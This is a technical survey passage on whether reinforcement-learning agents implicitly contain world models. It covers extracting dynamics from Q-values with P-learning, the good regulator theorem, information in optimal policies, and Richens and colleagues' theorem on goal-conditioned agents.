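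### Continuous states

A continuous environment has infinitely many possible next states, so whether the dynamics can be computed from the Q-values usually depends on how well the goals cover the state space. Letcher and colleagues study two kinds of goal. A threshold goal gives a reward of 1 if the agent is within a fixed distance of a target and 0 otherwise. A Gaussian goal gives a reward that falls off with distance from the target, following a bell curve.

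| States | Transitions | Goals that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Deterministic | One, for almost all rewards |
| Finite | At most N next states per action | N − 1 if the possible next states are known, otherwise 2N − 1, for almost all rewards |
| Finite | Random | As many as there are states, for almost all rewards |
| Continuous | Deterministic | Threshold goals covering the whole space, or a finite number of Gaussian goals, under further conditions |
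| Continuous | Random | Threshold goals covering the whole space, or Gaussian goals filling any small region, if the policy is the same for every goal |

For threshold goals in deterministic environments, the proof takes two states x and y and a goal region that contains x but not y. The episode ends when the agent enters the region. An action that leads to x has a Q-value of 1. An action that leads to y has a Q-value of at most γ, because the agent needs at least one more step to reach the goal. We can therefore tell from the Q-values for this goal whether an action leads to x or y. Distinguishing every pair of states this way takes infinitely many goals.

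Gaussian goals are more informative because their reward varies everywhere. In a deterministic environment with d dimensions, 2d + 1 Gaussian goals (five in two dimensions) are enough to compute the dynamics for almost any choice of targets. This holds if the agent follows one policy for all goals and its values are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness.

### Successor representations and optimal values

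There are earlier results of this kind. The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, records how often an agent that starts in one state can expect to visit each other state, with later visits discounted. For a fixed policy it is the matrix

Ψ = I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + … = (I − γP_π)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and P_π contains the transition probabilities averaged over the policy's actions. Rearranging gives P_π = (I − Ψ⁻¹)/γ. If an agent has one goal per state and follows the same policy for all of them, M is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Letcher and colleagues note that others had already shown it to be invertible in this special case. The inverse gives only the average effect of the policy's actions, so we still need the Q-values to find out what each individual action does.

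According to Letcher and colleagues, Turner proved in 2022 that optimal state values determine a deterministic environment up to isomorphism (roughly, up to relabelling), but that this fails in random environments. The original four-state environment shows why relabelling matters. V(S) for the goal of reaching L is 1 whether a leads to L and b to R or the other way round, since an optimal agent picks whichever action leads to L. Adding more goals wouldn't distinguish the two cases, but Q-values do, because they assign a separate number to each action.

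### P-learning

Letcher and colleagues introduce an algorithm called P-learning to solve the equations in practice. It starts with a guess at the dynamics and adjusts it to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, while the agent's Q-values and policy stay fixed. In a finite environment, each step is

P ← P − α Mᵀ(M P − Q)

where P and Q are the probabilities and Q-values for one state and action, and α is the step size. If α is small enough, the process converges to

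M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M) P₀

The first term contains everything about the dynamics that the Q-values determine. The second takes the rest from the initial guess, P₀, and is zero if the Q-values determine the dynamics completely.

P-learning therefore always returns an answer, even when the Q-values contain almost no information. For example, in the original four-state environment, with only the goal of reaching G, the correct Q-value of action a is 0.9. If we start by giving each next state a probability of 0.25, the predicted Q-value is 0.9025, so P-learning makes a tiny correction and stops with a probability of about 0.249 for each state. The Bellman equation then holds exactly, but the probabilities don't show that a leads to L. If we instead start by guessing that a leaves the agent in S, P-learning stops close to that guess.

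In this simple form, the probabilities also might not sum to 1 or even be positive, but Letcher and colleagues describe a version that corrects this after each step. For large or continuous environments, they replace the table of probabilities with a neural network. If the environment is deterministic, this network outputs a next state, and P-learning uses the agent's own Q-network to improve the prediction.

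### Grids, arms and cars

Letcher and colleagues trained agents using PQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and Hindsight Experience Replay, which lets an agent learn from a failed attempt as if it had been aiming for somewhere it actually reached. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds. They tested the extracted models by using them to plan for goals the agents had never trained on, then measuring how well the plans worked in the real environment.

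Their finite environment was Four Rooms, with 68 cells and four actions. They tried three versions of it:

| Version | Effect of an action | Training goals | Return on unseen goals | Assumption used in the extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Moves the agent in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal | Each action has one next state |
| Windy | Works half the time, otherwise turns 90° to either side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal | The next state is the current cell or one of its four neighbours |
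| Teleporting | Deterministic, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal | The probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1 |

They solved these small systems directly instead of using gradient descent. In the deterministic version, the error in the extracted model fell to zero, but they had added random noise to the rewards so that no two columns of M were equal. In the windy version, the assumption about neighbours reduced the number of unknown probabilities for each state and action from 68 to 5, so the theory for local environments would suggest four goals.

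The teleporting version needed far fewer than the 68 goals in the general guarantee. This is not very surprising, because 256 of the 272 combinations of state and action are still deterministic. Each teleporting cell has 16 possible destinations, so 15 goals would be enough if we knew those destinations, and 31 if we didn't. In one of the two test tasks, entering a teleporting cell ended the episode without reward. A good plan for that task avoids those cells, so the task hardly tests whether the model has learned where they lead.

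Planning with a model extracted from too few goals can be dangerous. In the poster's experiment on a 68-state grid, the agent had to reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell. With 40 training goals, the extracted model and the plan were both perfect. With 35, the plan was suboptimal, and with 30, it was dangerous.

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its state consists of two angles and two angular velocities, and the fingertip can reach up to two units from the base. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent on only four threshold goals, each to bring the fingertip close to a point one unit from the base. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the normalised error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. Plans made with this model were close to optimal for three new goals: a fingertip position at the limit of the arm's reach, a particular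 pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of angular velocities, although the agent had never been rewarded for reaching any velocity.

They then repeated the experiment with 42 network sizes and found that agents with higher returns had more accurate extracted models. The rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98, and a similar relationship held during training. This doesn't show that either one causes the other, because a network that can fit the Q-values more accurately should have both a higher return and a more accurate extracted model.

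In MountainCar, a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The model computed from the Q-values of an agent trained on four position goals had a normalised error of 0.0067. Planning with this model worked for new goals, including reaching a certain speed and climbing the hill without exceeding a speed limit. A second agent, trained on four velocity goals, gave almost the same model. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues suggest that agents trained on a few goals involving some variables tend to encode the dynamics of all the variables that matter for those goals.

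### Why do poor Q-values give good models?

The model learned from Reacher's Q-values is more accurate than the error bounds for finite environments would suggest. Those bounds cover the worst case, and some errors in the Q-values do little harm. P-learning relies on the relationship between a Q-value and the values one step later, not on whether either is correct. If γ = 0.99, as in these experiments, and every Q-value is too high by 1, the two sides of the Bellman equation differ by only 0.01. Q-learning reduces one-step differences of this kind, so it can produce values that are badly wrong but nearly consistent from one step to the next.

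The small number of goals is also less of a problem if we can assume that the next state is close to the current one. Reacher has four variables that change over time, and four goals give four equations for their next values. These equations contain information about velocity even though the rewards depend only on position, because the arm's velocity affects how soon it will reach a target. The equations might have several solutions that are far apart, but only one is likely to be close to the current state.

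The extraction method builds in this assumption. In both Reacher and MountainCar, the extraction network predicts the next state as s + h(s, a), where h is a learned change, which in Reacher starts close to zero. The initial prediction is therefore that the state barely changes, which is nearly true over a single step in these environments. In MountainCar, the track is 1.8 units long and the car moves at most 0.07 units per step. If normalising the error means dividing it by the variance of the position, a model in which the car never moved would have a position error of about 0.006. The extracted model's reported error of 0.0067 would be no better.

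The poster's figures are easier to interpret because they aren't normalised. Its MountainCar model, extracted from an agent with five goals, had a mean squared error of 0.00013. A model that always predicted no change would have an error of about 0.0008, averaged over position and velocity and over evenly spread states, so the extracted model captured most of the change. The planning results are even stronger evidence, because a model in which the car never moves can't be used to plan a route up the hill.

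Letcher and colleagues don't report how well such a no-change model would do, or what P-learning would extract from an untrained agent. Their closest thing to a control is a comparison of network sizes and stages of training in Reacher. Worse agents gave worse models under the same extraction method, so the method's built-in assumptions can't explain all of the accuracy. The deterministic grid provides cleaner evidence, because matching columns recovered every transition there without favouring nearby cells.

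The two MountainCar models share most of their error, which is harder to interpret. If each model's errors came from its own agent's Q-values, we would expect agents with such different goals to produce different errors. The overlap suggests that much of the error comes from something the models have in common, such as the extraction network or the way the agents were trained.

### What the extraction requires

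P-learning needs Q-values for every action, the policy, the discount factor and the reward function for each goal, so it does not apply to agents that learn only a policy. Letcher and colleagues also note that their results do not cover environments that the agent only partly observes. They have no proof for random continuous environments when the agent follows different policies for different goals, and they have not tested the method on very large finite environments.

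Their theorems cover only what can be identified from the Q-values, not what the agent's network represents or uses. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values has a single best-fitting model. Even randomly chosen Q-values would usually determine one, although it might contain negative probabilities. So the existence of a unique model is not evidence of what an agent has learned. The evidence for learning is that the models extracted from well-trained agents are accurate.

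## What does a good policy for one task reveal about its environment?

Q-values assign a number to every action in every state. A policy can be far less informative, since it may specify only one action per state, and for many trained agents an observer sees only the policy. Still, if an agent performs one task optimally, its choices must depend somehow on how the environment works. Attempts to determine how much those choices reveal go back to 1970.

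### The good regulator theorem

The first attempt came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a regulator that responds to a system's states. The system is in state s with a fixed probability p(s), the regulator takes action r with probability p(r | s), and a fixed function ψ gives the outcome, z = ψ(r, s). The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

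H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log p(z)

as small as possible. Entropy is 0 if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied.

For example, suppose a greenhouse has cold days half the time and hot days the other half. Heating on a cold day or venting on a hot day keeps it mild, while venting on a cold day freezes it and heating on a hot day scorches it. A regulator that always heats on cold days and vents on hot ones keeps the greenhouse mild every day, so the entropy of the outcome is 0. If it instead vents on half of the cold days, the greenhouse is mild 75% of the time and freezing 25% of the time, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits.

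The proof starts from a regulator like the second one, which in some state takes two actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability between the actions in the right direction makes the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. So an optimal regulator never mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state. It may still mix actions with the same outcome, but we can keep one of them and drop the rest without changing the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function h from the system's states to actions.

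That function is the "model" in the paper's title. Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone who designs a regulator must make a model, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Erdogan (2021), in *Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that people usually take the result as a strong argument for model-based methods in AI.

The theorem doesn't support these conclusions, because even a constant policy can count as a model. If the regulator had a third action, insulating the greenhouse, that kept it mild in any weather, it could insulate every day and be optimal without a thermometer. A regulator that could freeze the greenhouse every day would do equally well, because entropy measures how regular the outcomes are, not how good they are.

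The closest thing to a transition function in this set-up is ψ, which gives the outcome of each action in each state. A designer would need to know ψ to find the best regulator, but the theorem doesn't require the regulator to represent it. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that even the claim about h has an exception, since some optimal regulators are "unnecessarily complex" and are not models at all. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main result correct but trivial.

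### Remembering for a task not yet known

Another objection, from *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), is that the proof lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. Suppose instead that the regulator observes only some data X, such as a thermometer reading, and maximises expected utility. Two readings that imply the same probabilities for the weather then give it the same decision problem, so a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. It behaves as if it had calculated the posterior P(S | X), the probability of each system state given the data, and chosen its response using only that. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also allows outcomes that remain random once the state and action are fixed.

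The "as if" conclusion is still weak, because a lookup table from readings to actions would behave the same way. Wentworth therefore changes the problem so that the regulator has to store information. The regulator first receives X and keeps a memory, M. It then loses access to X, receives a second input, Y, which determines the task, and acts using M and Y.

For example, suppose a coin is in one of two boxes and, given a clue X, it is in the left box with probability p. If the task is always to pick a box, the agent needs to remember only whether p is above 0.5. Now suppose Y is the price q of a ticket that pays 1 if the coin is in the left box. The agent should buy if p is greater than q, but it doesn't know q when it decides what to remember. Clues with p = 0.6 and p = 0.9 lead to the same choice at most prices, but at 0.75 the agent should buy only if p = 0.9. If any price can come up,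 the memory has to determine p.

The general proof has two halves:

- If two values of X give the same posterior, they call for the same action in every task, so a memory that stores as little as possible doesn't distinguish them.
- If two values of X give different posteriors, and the tasks are varied enough that the best action differs in at least one of them, the memory must distinguish them.

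M is then the posterior, up to a choice of encoding. This holds only if decisions are optimal, the data arrive before the task is known, the tasks are varied enough, and the memory contains nothing unnecessary.

The last condition matters for trained networks because an agent that stored all of X could also decide optimally. Its memory would still determine the posterior, since the second half of the proof doesn't need minimal storage. But that memory could be a raw log of the data. Reward alone gives an agent no incentive to discard any of it, although limited capacity might.

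The coin example also doesn't give the agent a world model as Richens and colleagues define it, because the agent remembers where the coin probably is, not what would happen if it moved the boxes. To get a world model from the argument, we would have to let S be the transition function and X the agent's past experience. The proof allows this, but the later tasks would have to be varied enough that any two different beliefs about the dynamics called for different behaviour in at least one of them. A single fixed task usually won't meet that condition.

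### Beliefs supplied by an observer

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) also concerns a single task but defines having a model differently. It considers a deterministic agent whose internal state x determines its action and changes in response to its sensors. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state x and environment state y count as good. The agent is a good regulator if the good combinations include a non-empty set K that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

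The observer can then treat each internal state x as a belief that the environment is in one of the states K pairs with x. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always update consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state that is still possible given the old belief, the true dynamics, the action and the reading. This follows from the definition of K. If the agent's and environment's states are paired in K now, they will be paired in K at the next step, so the next belief must include the environment's actual next state.

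The theorem covers every good regulator in this setting, even one that observes its environment only partly, but the model can be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. At the other extreme, the changing beliefs of a detective who rules out suspects one by one would reflect real knowledge of the case. Virgo and colleagues don't offer a way to separate the trivial part of an interpretation from the rest. They also reject the conclusion that designers must begin by building a model.

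A bigger limitation is that the observer needs the environment's dynamics to construct the interpretation, so the theorem gives no way to compute those dynamics from the agent. An agent that can regulate several environments also has a valid interpretation for each, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which environment it is in.

### How many bits does an optimal policy carry?

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much we learn about an environment's dynamics from seeing an agent's optimal policy, if we know the agent's reward function but nothing about the dynamics. They measure this by mutual information, the average reduction in our uncertainty, in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

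There was a precursor in control theory. According to Harwood and colleagues, Touchette and Lloyd showed in 2004 that a controller's information about its environment limits how far it can reduce entropy, but their model covers only a single time step. The new result covers the usual goals of reinforcement learning. In an environment with n states and m actions, if every possible transition function is equally likely beforehand, a deterministic optimal policy carries exactly

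n log₂ m bits

about the transition function.

The smallest interesting case has two states, 1 and 2, with a higher reward in state 2. Let actions a and b lead from state 1 to state 2 with probabilities p_a and p_b. Reaching state 2 is always better, so the optimal action is the one with the higher probability. The possible pairs (p_a, p_b) form a square, and its diagonal divides it into two equal triangles, one where a is better and one where b is better. If the agent chooses a, we learn which triangle contains the true pair, which is one bit of information. Its choice in state 2 gives us another bit.

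Seeing the choice raises our best estimate of p_a from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers our best estimate of p_b from 1/2 to 1/3. But p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.8 would lead to the same choice as 0.2 and 0.1, so we still have no useful bound on either probability. Richens and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

### Why every policy is equally likely

The general proof uses the same symmetry as the square. Given any two deterministic policies, π₁ and π₂, we can swap the transition probabilities of their chosen actions in each state where they differ. In the altered environment, π₂ moves between states exactly as π₁ did in the original, so it earns the same reward. If π₁ was optimal before the swap, π₂ is optimal after it. Swapping twice restores the original environment, and swapping doesn't change volumes in the space of environments. Each policy is therefore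 optimal in an equally large share of that space.

Harwood and colleagues also have to show that ties are negligible, like the diagonal of the square. With discounted rewards, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in the transition probabilities, so two policies' values are either equal in every environment or equal only in a set of environments with zero volume. To rule out the first case, they construct an environment where π₁ does better than π₂. They pick one state where the policies choose different actions. The action π₁ takes there always leads to the state with the highest reward, and every other action in the environment leads to a random state.

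The agent has m options in each of n states, so there are mⁿ deterministic policies. Knowing which one is optimal narrows the environment down to one of mⁿ equal parts of the space, which gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information about it.

Whatever our prior, learning which of mⁿ policies an agent has can give us at most this much information. The theorem shows that we get all of it. The prior doesn't have to be uniform for this, but it must stay the same if we relabel the actions. An observer who already knows that the action "north" usually moves a robot north doesn't have such a prior and may learn less.

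The reward function can't be constant, since every policy would then be optimal, and it must depend only on states. If it penalized action b by more than the rewards from states could make up for, the agent would always choose a, and we would learn nothing about the dynamics. Apart from these two conditions, the reward function can be anything. The result holds for discounted rewards, long-run average rewards and totals over a fixed number of steps (with a single step, the agent must have some chance of starting in each state).

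Ties have no volume under the uniform prior, but they are common in environments that people design. In the original four-state environment, where the only reward is for reaching G, all 16 policies are optimal. If the agent always took action a in S, an observer who relied on the theorem would wrongly infer that a was better than b. Deterministic environments also have no volume under the uniform prior, so the exact figure of n log₂ m may not hold for a prior over deterministic environments alone.

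### Four bits and 24 parameters

For four states and two actions, the optimal policy carries 4 log₂ 2 = 4 bits. The transition function has four probabilities for each of the eight state-action pairs. Because each set of four sums to 1, only three are free to vary, which gives 24 free parameters, or nm(n − 1) for n states and m actions.

To compare bits with real-valued parameters, we can count the bits needed to specify a world model with an error of at most 0.1. For one state and action, the possible values of the three free probabilities fill a tetrahedron with a volume of 1/6. Knowing each probability to within 0.1 confines them to a cube with sides of 0.2 and a volume of 0.008, which covers at most 4.8% of the tetrahedron. That takes at least 4.38 bits, so all eight combinations of state and action take at least 35 bits, while the policy provides 4.

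The gap widens in larger environments, because the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of states and the number of parameters grows roughly with its square:

| States | Actions | Bits in an optimal policy | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 68 | 4 | 136 | 18,224 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 3,322 | 9,990,000 |

Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour needs. But the bound is exactly the amount of information needed to write down the policy, so a list of the best action in each state already contains all of it. They make no claim about how an agent stores the information.

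They also leave open what happens with policies that are random, slightly suboptimal or dependent on memory, and with environments the agent only partly observes. Some of these policies could reveal more. For example, if an agent's action probabilities depended in a known way on its Q-values, we could work out the differences between the Q-values from how often it chose each action.

Policies for more tasks can also reveal more about the environment. An agent with a separate deterministic policy for each of k reward functions can reveal at most k times n log₂ m bits. With four states and two actions, at least nine such tasks would be needed to reach the 35 bits required for an error of 0.1, and more if the policies reveal some of the same information.

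## Does competence at many goals force dynamics into the policy?

A policy for one task contains too little information to determine the transition probabilities, but a goal-conditioned agent has a policy for every goal it accepts. Richens and colleagues prove that if such an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its choices alone determine the dynamics to within a bounded error. Their method doesn't require Q-values or access to the agent's network.

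### Goals with several steps

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must be able to reach any state from any other. It observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy. There is no reward function or discount factor, because the agent is judged only on whether it achieves its goal.

The four-state environment does not qualify, because the episode ends at G. Suppose instead that both actions in G lead back to S and that, as in the random version, action a leads from S to L with probability 0.7 and to R with probability 0.3.

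A basic goal specifies some states or actions and a time: now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues write these goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and combine them in two ways:

- A *sequential goal* is a list of basic goals that the agent must achieve in order. The number of items on the list is its *depth*. "Eventually take action a in S, then enter L at the next step" has depth 2.
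- An *either-or goal* joins several sequential goals, and the agent succeeds if it achieves any one of them. Its depth is that of the longest.

Their example of an either-or goal is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare how likely each plan is to work.

An agent has *failure rate* δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

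P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible policy succeeds)

The standard is relative to the best policy. If that policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

### The error bound

Theorem 1 states that the policy of any such agent, for n above 1, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

| P̂ − P | ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

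For an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound works out as follows:

| True probability P | Bound at n = 11 | Bound at n = 101 | Bound at n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

Greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 has the same bound at n = 901 as one with δ = 0.1 at n = 101. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with even modest success at very deep goals must have learned a highly accurate model.

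If P is 0 or 1, the bound is zero. In the deterministic four-state environment, a competent agent's choices would therefore reveal exactly where each exit from S leads, which the Q-values for one goal could not.

### Finding the switching point

The blog post *Turns out general agents contain world models* explains the idea behind the proof with a choice between two bets. One pays $50 if a ten-sided die shows 1, and the other pays a smaller sum if it shows anything else. We raise the smaller sum until the player switches to the second bet. If the player switches at $10, they are acting as if the chance of a 1 were 1/6, because 50 × 1/6 = 10 × 5/6. A player who knew the true chance of 1/10 would switch at about $5.56.

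Richens and colleagues vary a number of successes instead of a sum of money. To find the probability p that action a leads from S to L, they give the agent an either-or goal about t tries of that action:

- take action a now, then make the transition to L happen at most k times in t tries
- take action b now, then make it happen more than k times in t tries

The first action only commits the agent to one alternative. The agent must then repeatedly return to S and take action a. Because there is no deadline and every state is reachable, a good policy returns to S with probability 1. Each try then succeeds with probability p, whatever route the agent took. The number of successes, X, follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in t tosses of a biased coin.

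For ten tries and p = 0.7, the agent faces these odds:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | b |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | b |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | a |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | a |

An optimal agent switches from b to a at k = 7. Dividing 7 by the number of tries gives 0.7, the correct probability. In general, the switch occurs at the median of X, which is within 1 of its mean, tp.

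A less competent agent can miss the correct switching point, but not by much. With δ = 0.5, it can choose either alternative whenever the worse one is at least half as likely as the better one. That is true at k = 6 and k = 7 but not at 5 or 8, so it switches at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8.

For the general bound, let k* be the switching point. The failure rate implies that X has a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of being k* or more, and the same probability of being k* or less. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean, then gives

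| k* − tp | ≤ √( tp(1 − p) / (1 − δ) )

Each try adds two items to the goal (take a in S, then see where it leads), and the first action adds one, so the depth is n = 2t + 1. Dividing by t and substituting (n − 1)/2 for t gives the bound in the theorem. If δ is small and n is large, a finer argument shows that the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n.

### Rare transitions

For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.015, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. A depth of 101 allows 50 tries, and the transition has a 60% chance of never happening in 50 tries, so "at most k" is the better choice for every k from 0 upwards. An agent that believed the transition was impossible would make the same choices, all of them optimal. To guarantee an error below a tenth of the true probability, we would need goals about 22,000 steps deep.

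Richens and colleagues infer that agents with limited depth or some failures need not know about rare transitions. This is clear for the goals in the proof, but their full definition of competence is stricter. It measures failure relative to the best possible policy, so it also covers goals that even that policy rarely achieves. If action a is the only way to reach some state at the next step, and it works 1% of the time, a competent agent with that goal must still choose a. The agent therefore cannot always treat the transition as impossible, although the theorem leaves the transition's probability uncertain.

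### Looking one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if an agent that cares only about the next step is optimal for every goal of the form "enter one of these states at the next step", its policy provides no bound on any transition probability.

The best choice for such a goal is the action most likely to lead to the listed states. If all actions in a state had identical effects, every choice there would be optimal, so any pattern of choices would be compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1.

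As in the earlier two-state environment, an agent's choice between actions shows only how unknown probabilities compare. The goals in Theorem 1 make the agent choose between two outcomes of the same action. Even with a single try, a choice between "a leads to L" and "a leads elsewhere" shows whether p is above 0.5. An agent with only one-step goals never faces that choice, because each goal depends on the outcome of its first action. Unlike its choices, its Q-values for those goals would reveal p directly.

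### True dynamics or the agent's beliefs?

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two familiar problems. In planning, we know the dynamics and the goal and work out a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, we know the dynamics and an agent's policy and work out its goal, or reward function. In their theorem, we know the goals and the policy and work out the dynamics. Inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward function only if we see optimal policies in several environments, and similarly, recovering the dynamics takes policies for several goals.

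The result also resembles representation theorems, the best known of which is the statistician Leonard Savage's. These theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it had beliefs and a utility function and maximised expected utility. But the beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues note that one could assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, and this would not show that it had learned anything.

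Theorem 1 avoids this problem by assuming success in the real environment. An agent with false beliefs about the odds would choose badly and exceed the failure rate the theorem allows. If we assume only that the agent is competent according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. This version requires less of the agent than Savage's, since the agent can plan imperfectly and need not rank all its options. But it presupposes a model, so it cannot show that the agent must have one.

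### Recovering models from planning agents

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. Their agents took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, estimated the transition probabilities from the observed outcomes, and used those estimates to plan for each goal. They tested ten agents for each amount of experience.

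The recovery algorithm saw only the agents' choices. It used simpler goals than the proof does, offering a choice between a run of consecutive successes and a run of consecutive failures. The average error in the recovered probabilities depended on the agents' experience and the depth of the goals:

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
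| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent violated the theorem's assumption, because at every depth there were some goals at which it failed completely (δ = 1). The theorem guarantees nothing in this case, but the algorithm still recovered fairly accurate models. Richens and colleagues also measured the greatest depth at which each agent's average failure rate stayed at 4% or less. The models' average error scaled roughly as one over the square root of this depth, as the worst-case bound does.

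Most of the remaining error at large depths seems to come from the agents themselves. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. If an action has five equally likely outcomes, frequencies from 100 tries differ from the true probabilities by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the reported error. The algorithm apparently recovered what the agents had learned almost perfectly.

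That is good evidence for the algorithm, but weak evidence about model-free agents. The agents in the experiment built an explicit model and planned with it, so the algorithm was certain to have a model to recover. The experiment doesn't show that an agent trained without an explicit model would learn one.

It also doesn't show that average competence is enough in general. The algorithm in the proof raises k one step at a time and stops the first time the agent chooses "at most k". Suppose p = 0.7 and there are 50 tries, and the agent chooses correctly at every k except k = 1. Its average failure rate is only about 2%, but the algorithm stops at k = 1 and estimates p as 0.01. A procedure that used all 50 answers would easily detect the mistake. Errors scattered over many goals would be harder to correct, and Richens and colleagues prove no bound for them.

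### Random policies, hidden states and simpler goals

The theorem assumes that the policy is deterministic and that the agent sees the full state, which excludes many trained agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For random policies, the procedure looks for the point where the agent starts to favour one first action over the other. The failure rate must be below 0.5, because an agent could toss a coin to pick its first action and then pursue the corresponding alternative perfectly. It would succeed exactly half the time at every k, so its failure rate would never exceed 0.5, yet its choices would contain no information about p. A deterministic agent cannot randomise in this way, which is why Theorem 1 holds even for δ = 0.9. The bound for random policies is also looser, at about 0.12 for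 P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 tries, compared with 0.07 for deterministic agents.

More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when states are hidden and the agent receives only observations, even if every state produces the same observation and the agent never knows where it is. This works because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually take action a in S as many times as the goal requires, and each try still succeeds with probability p. Random movement is therefore optimal after the first action, and the agent only has to know which alternative is more likely.

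Cifuentes acknowledges that this result depends heavily on the framework. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in an environment where every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing any of the dynamics. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because random movement would no longer be optimal. We can therefore conclude little from the result about what an agent must learn to navigate an environment that it only partly sees.

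Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the formal language, "at most 25 successes in 50 tries" has to be written as a list of every permitted sequence of successes and failures, and about 126 trillion sequences have exactly 25 successes. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, where the transition either happens r times in a row or fails to happen s times in a row. The best chances of success are pʳ and (1 − p)ˢ, respectively.

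Suppose p = 0.3. Ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, two successes have a probability of 0.09, and three have a probability of 0.027. An optimal agent would choose two successes over ten failures, but ten failures over three successes. These two choices imply that p lies between about 0.245 and 0.302. For deterministic policies with δ below 0.5, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the general bound of Theorem 1. The experiment by Richens and colleagues had already used goals of this kind, but without such a strong guarantee.

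These goals are easy to describe but can be almost impossible to achieve. If p = 0.5, the chance of fifty successes in a row is less than one in a quadrillion. An agent learning by trial and error would practically never achieve such a goal, so reward would not teach it which of two such goals to prefer. The planning agents in the experiment could choose because they calculated the odds from their models. The counting goals in the original proof don't have this problem, since one of the two alternatives always has at least a 50% chance of success.

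### Does any agent meet the assumption?

The number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, according to Cifuentes, and the definition of competence covers all of them. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses far fewer, only one goal per transition for each value of k. In their 20-state environment, that would still come to about 100,000 goals for 50 tries per transition. They suggest applying the algorithm to recent agents that can follow new instructions in linear temporal logic without further training, but they don't test any.

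Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that a single failure rate for all goals is unrealistic. They prove that for any δ below 1, a suboptimal agent that bases its actions only on the goal and current state will have a failure rate above δ on some sufficiently deep goal. This can happen because small disadvantages compound. If an agent does 1% worse than the best policy at some step, and a goal requires that step 230 times in a row, the agent succeeds only about a tenth as often as the best policy.

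This weakens the claim that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an arbitrarily accurate model if n is large enough, because δ cannot stay fixed as n grows for the agents Lu and colleagues consider. It doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which sets a maximum depth and also covers agents that remember their history.

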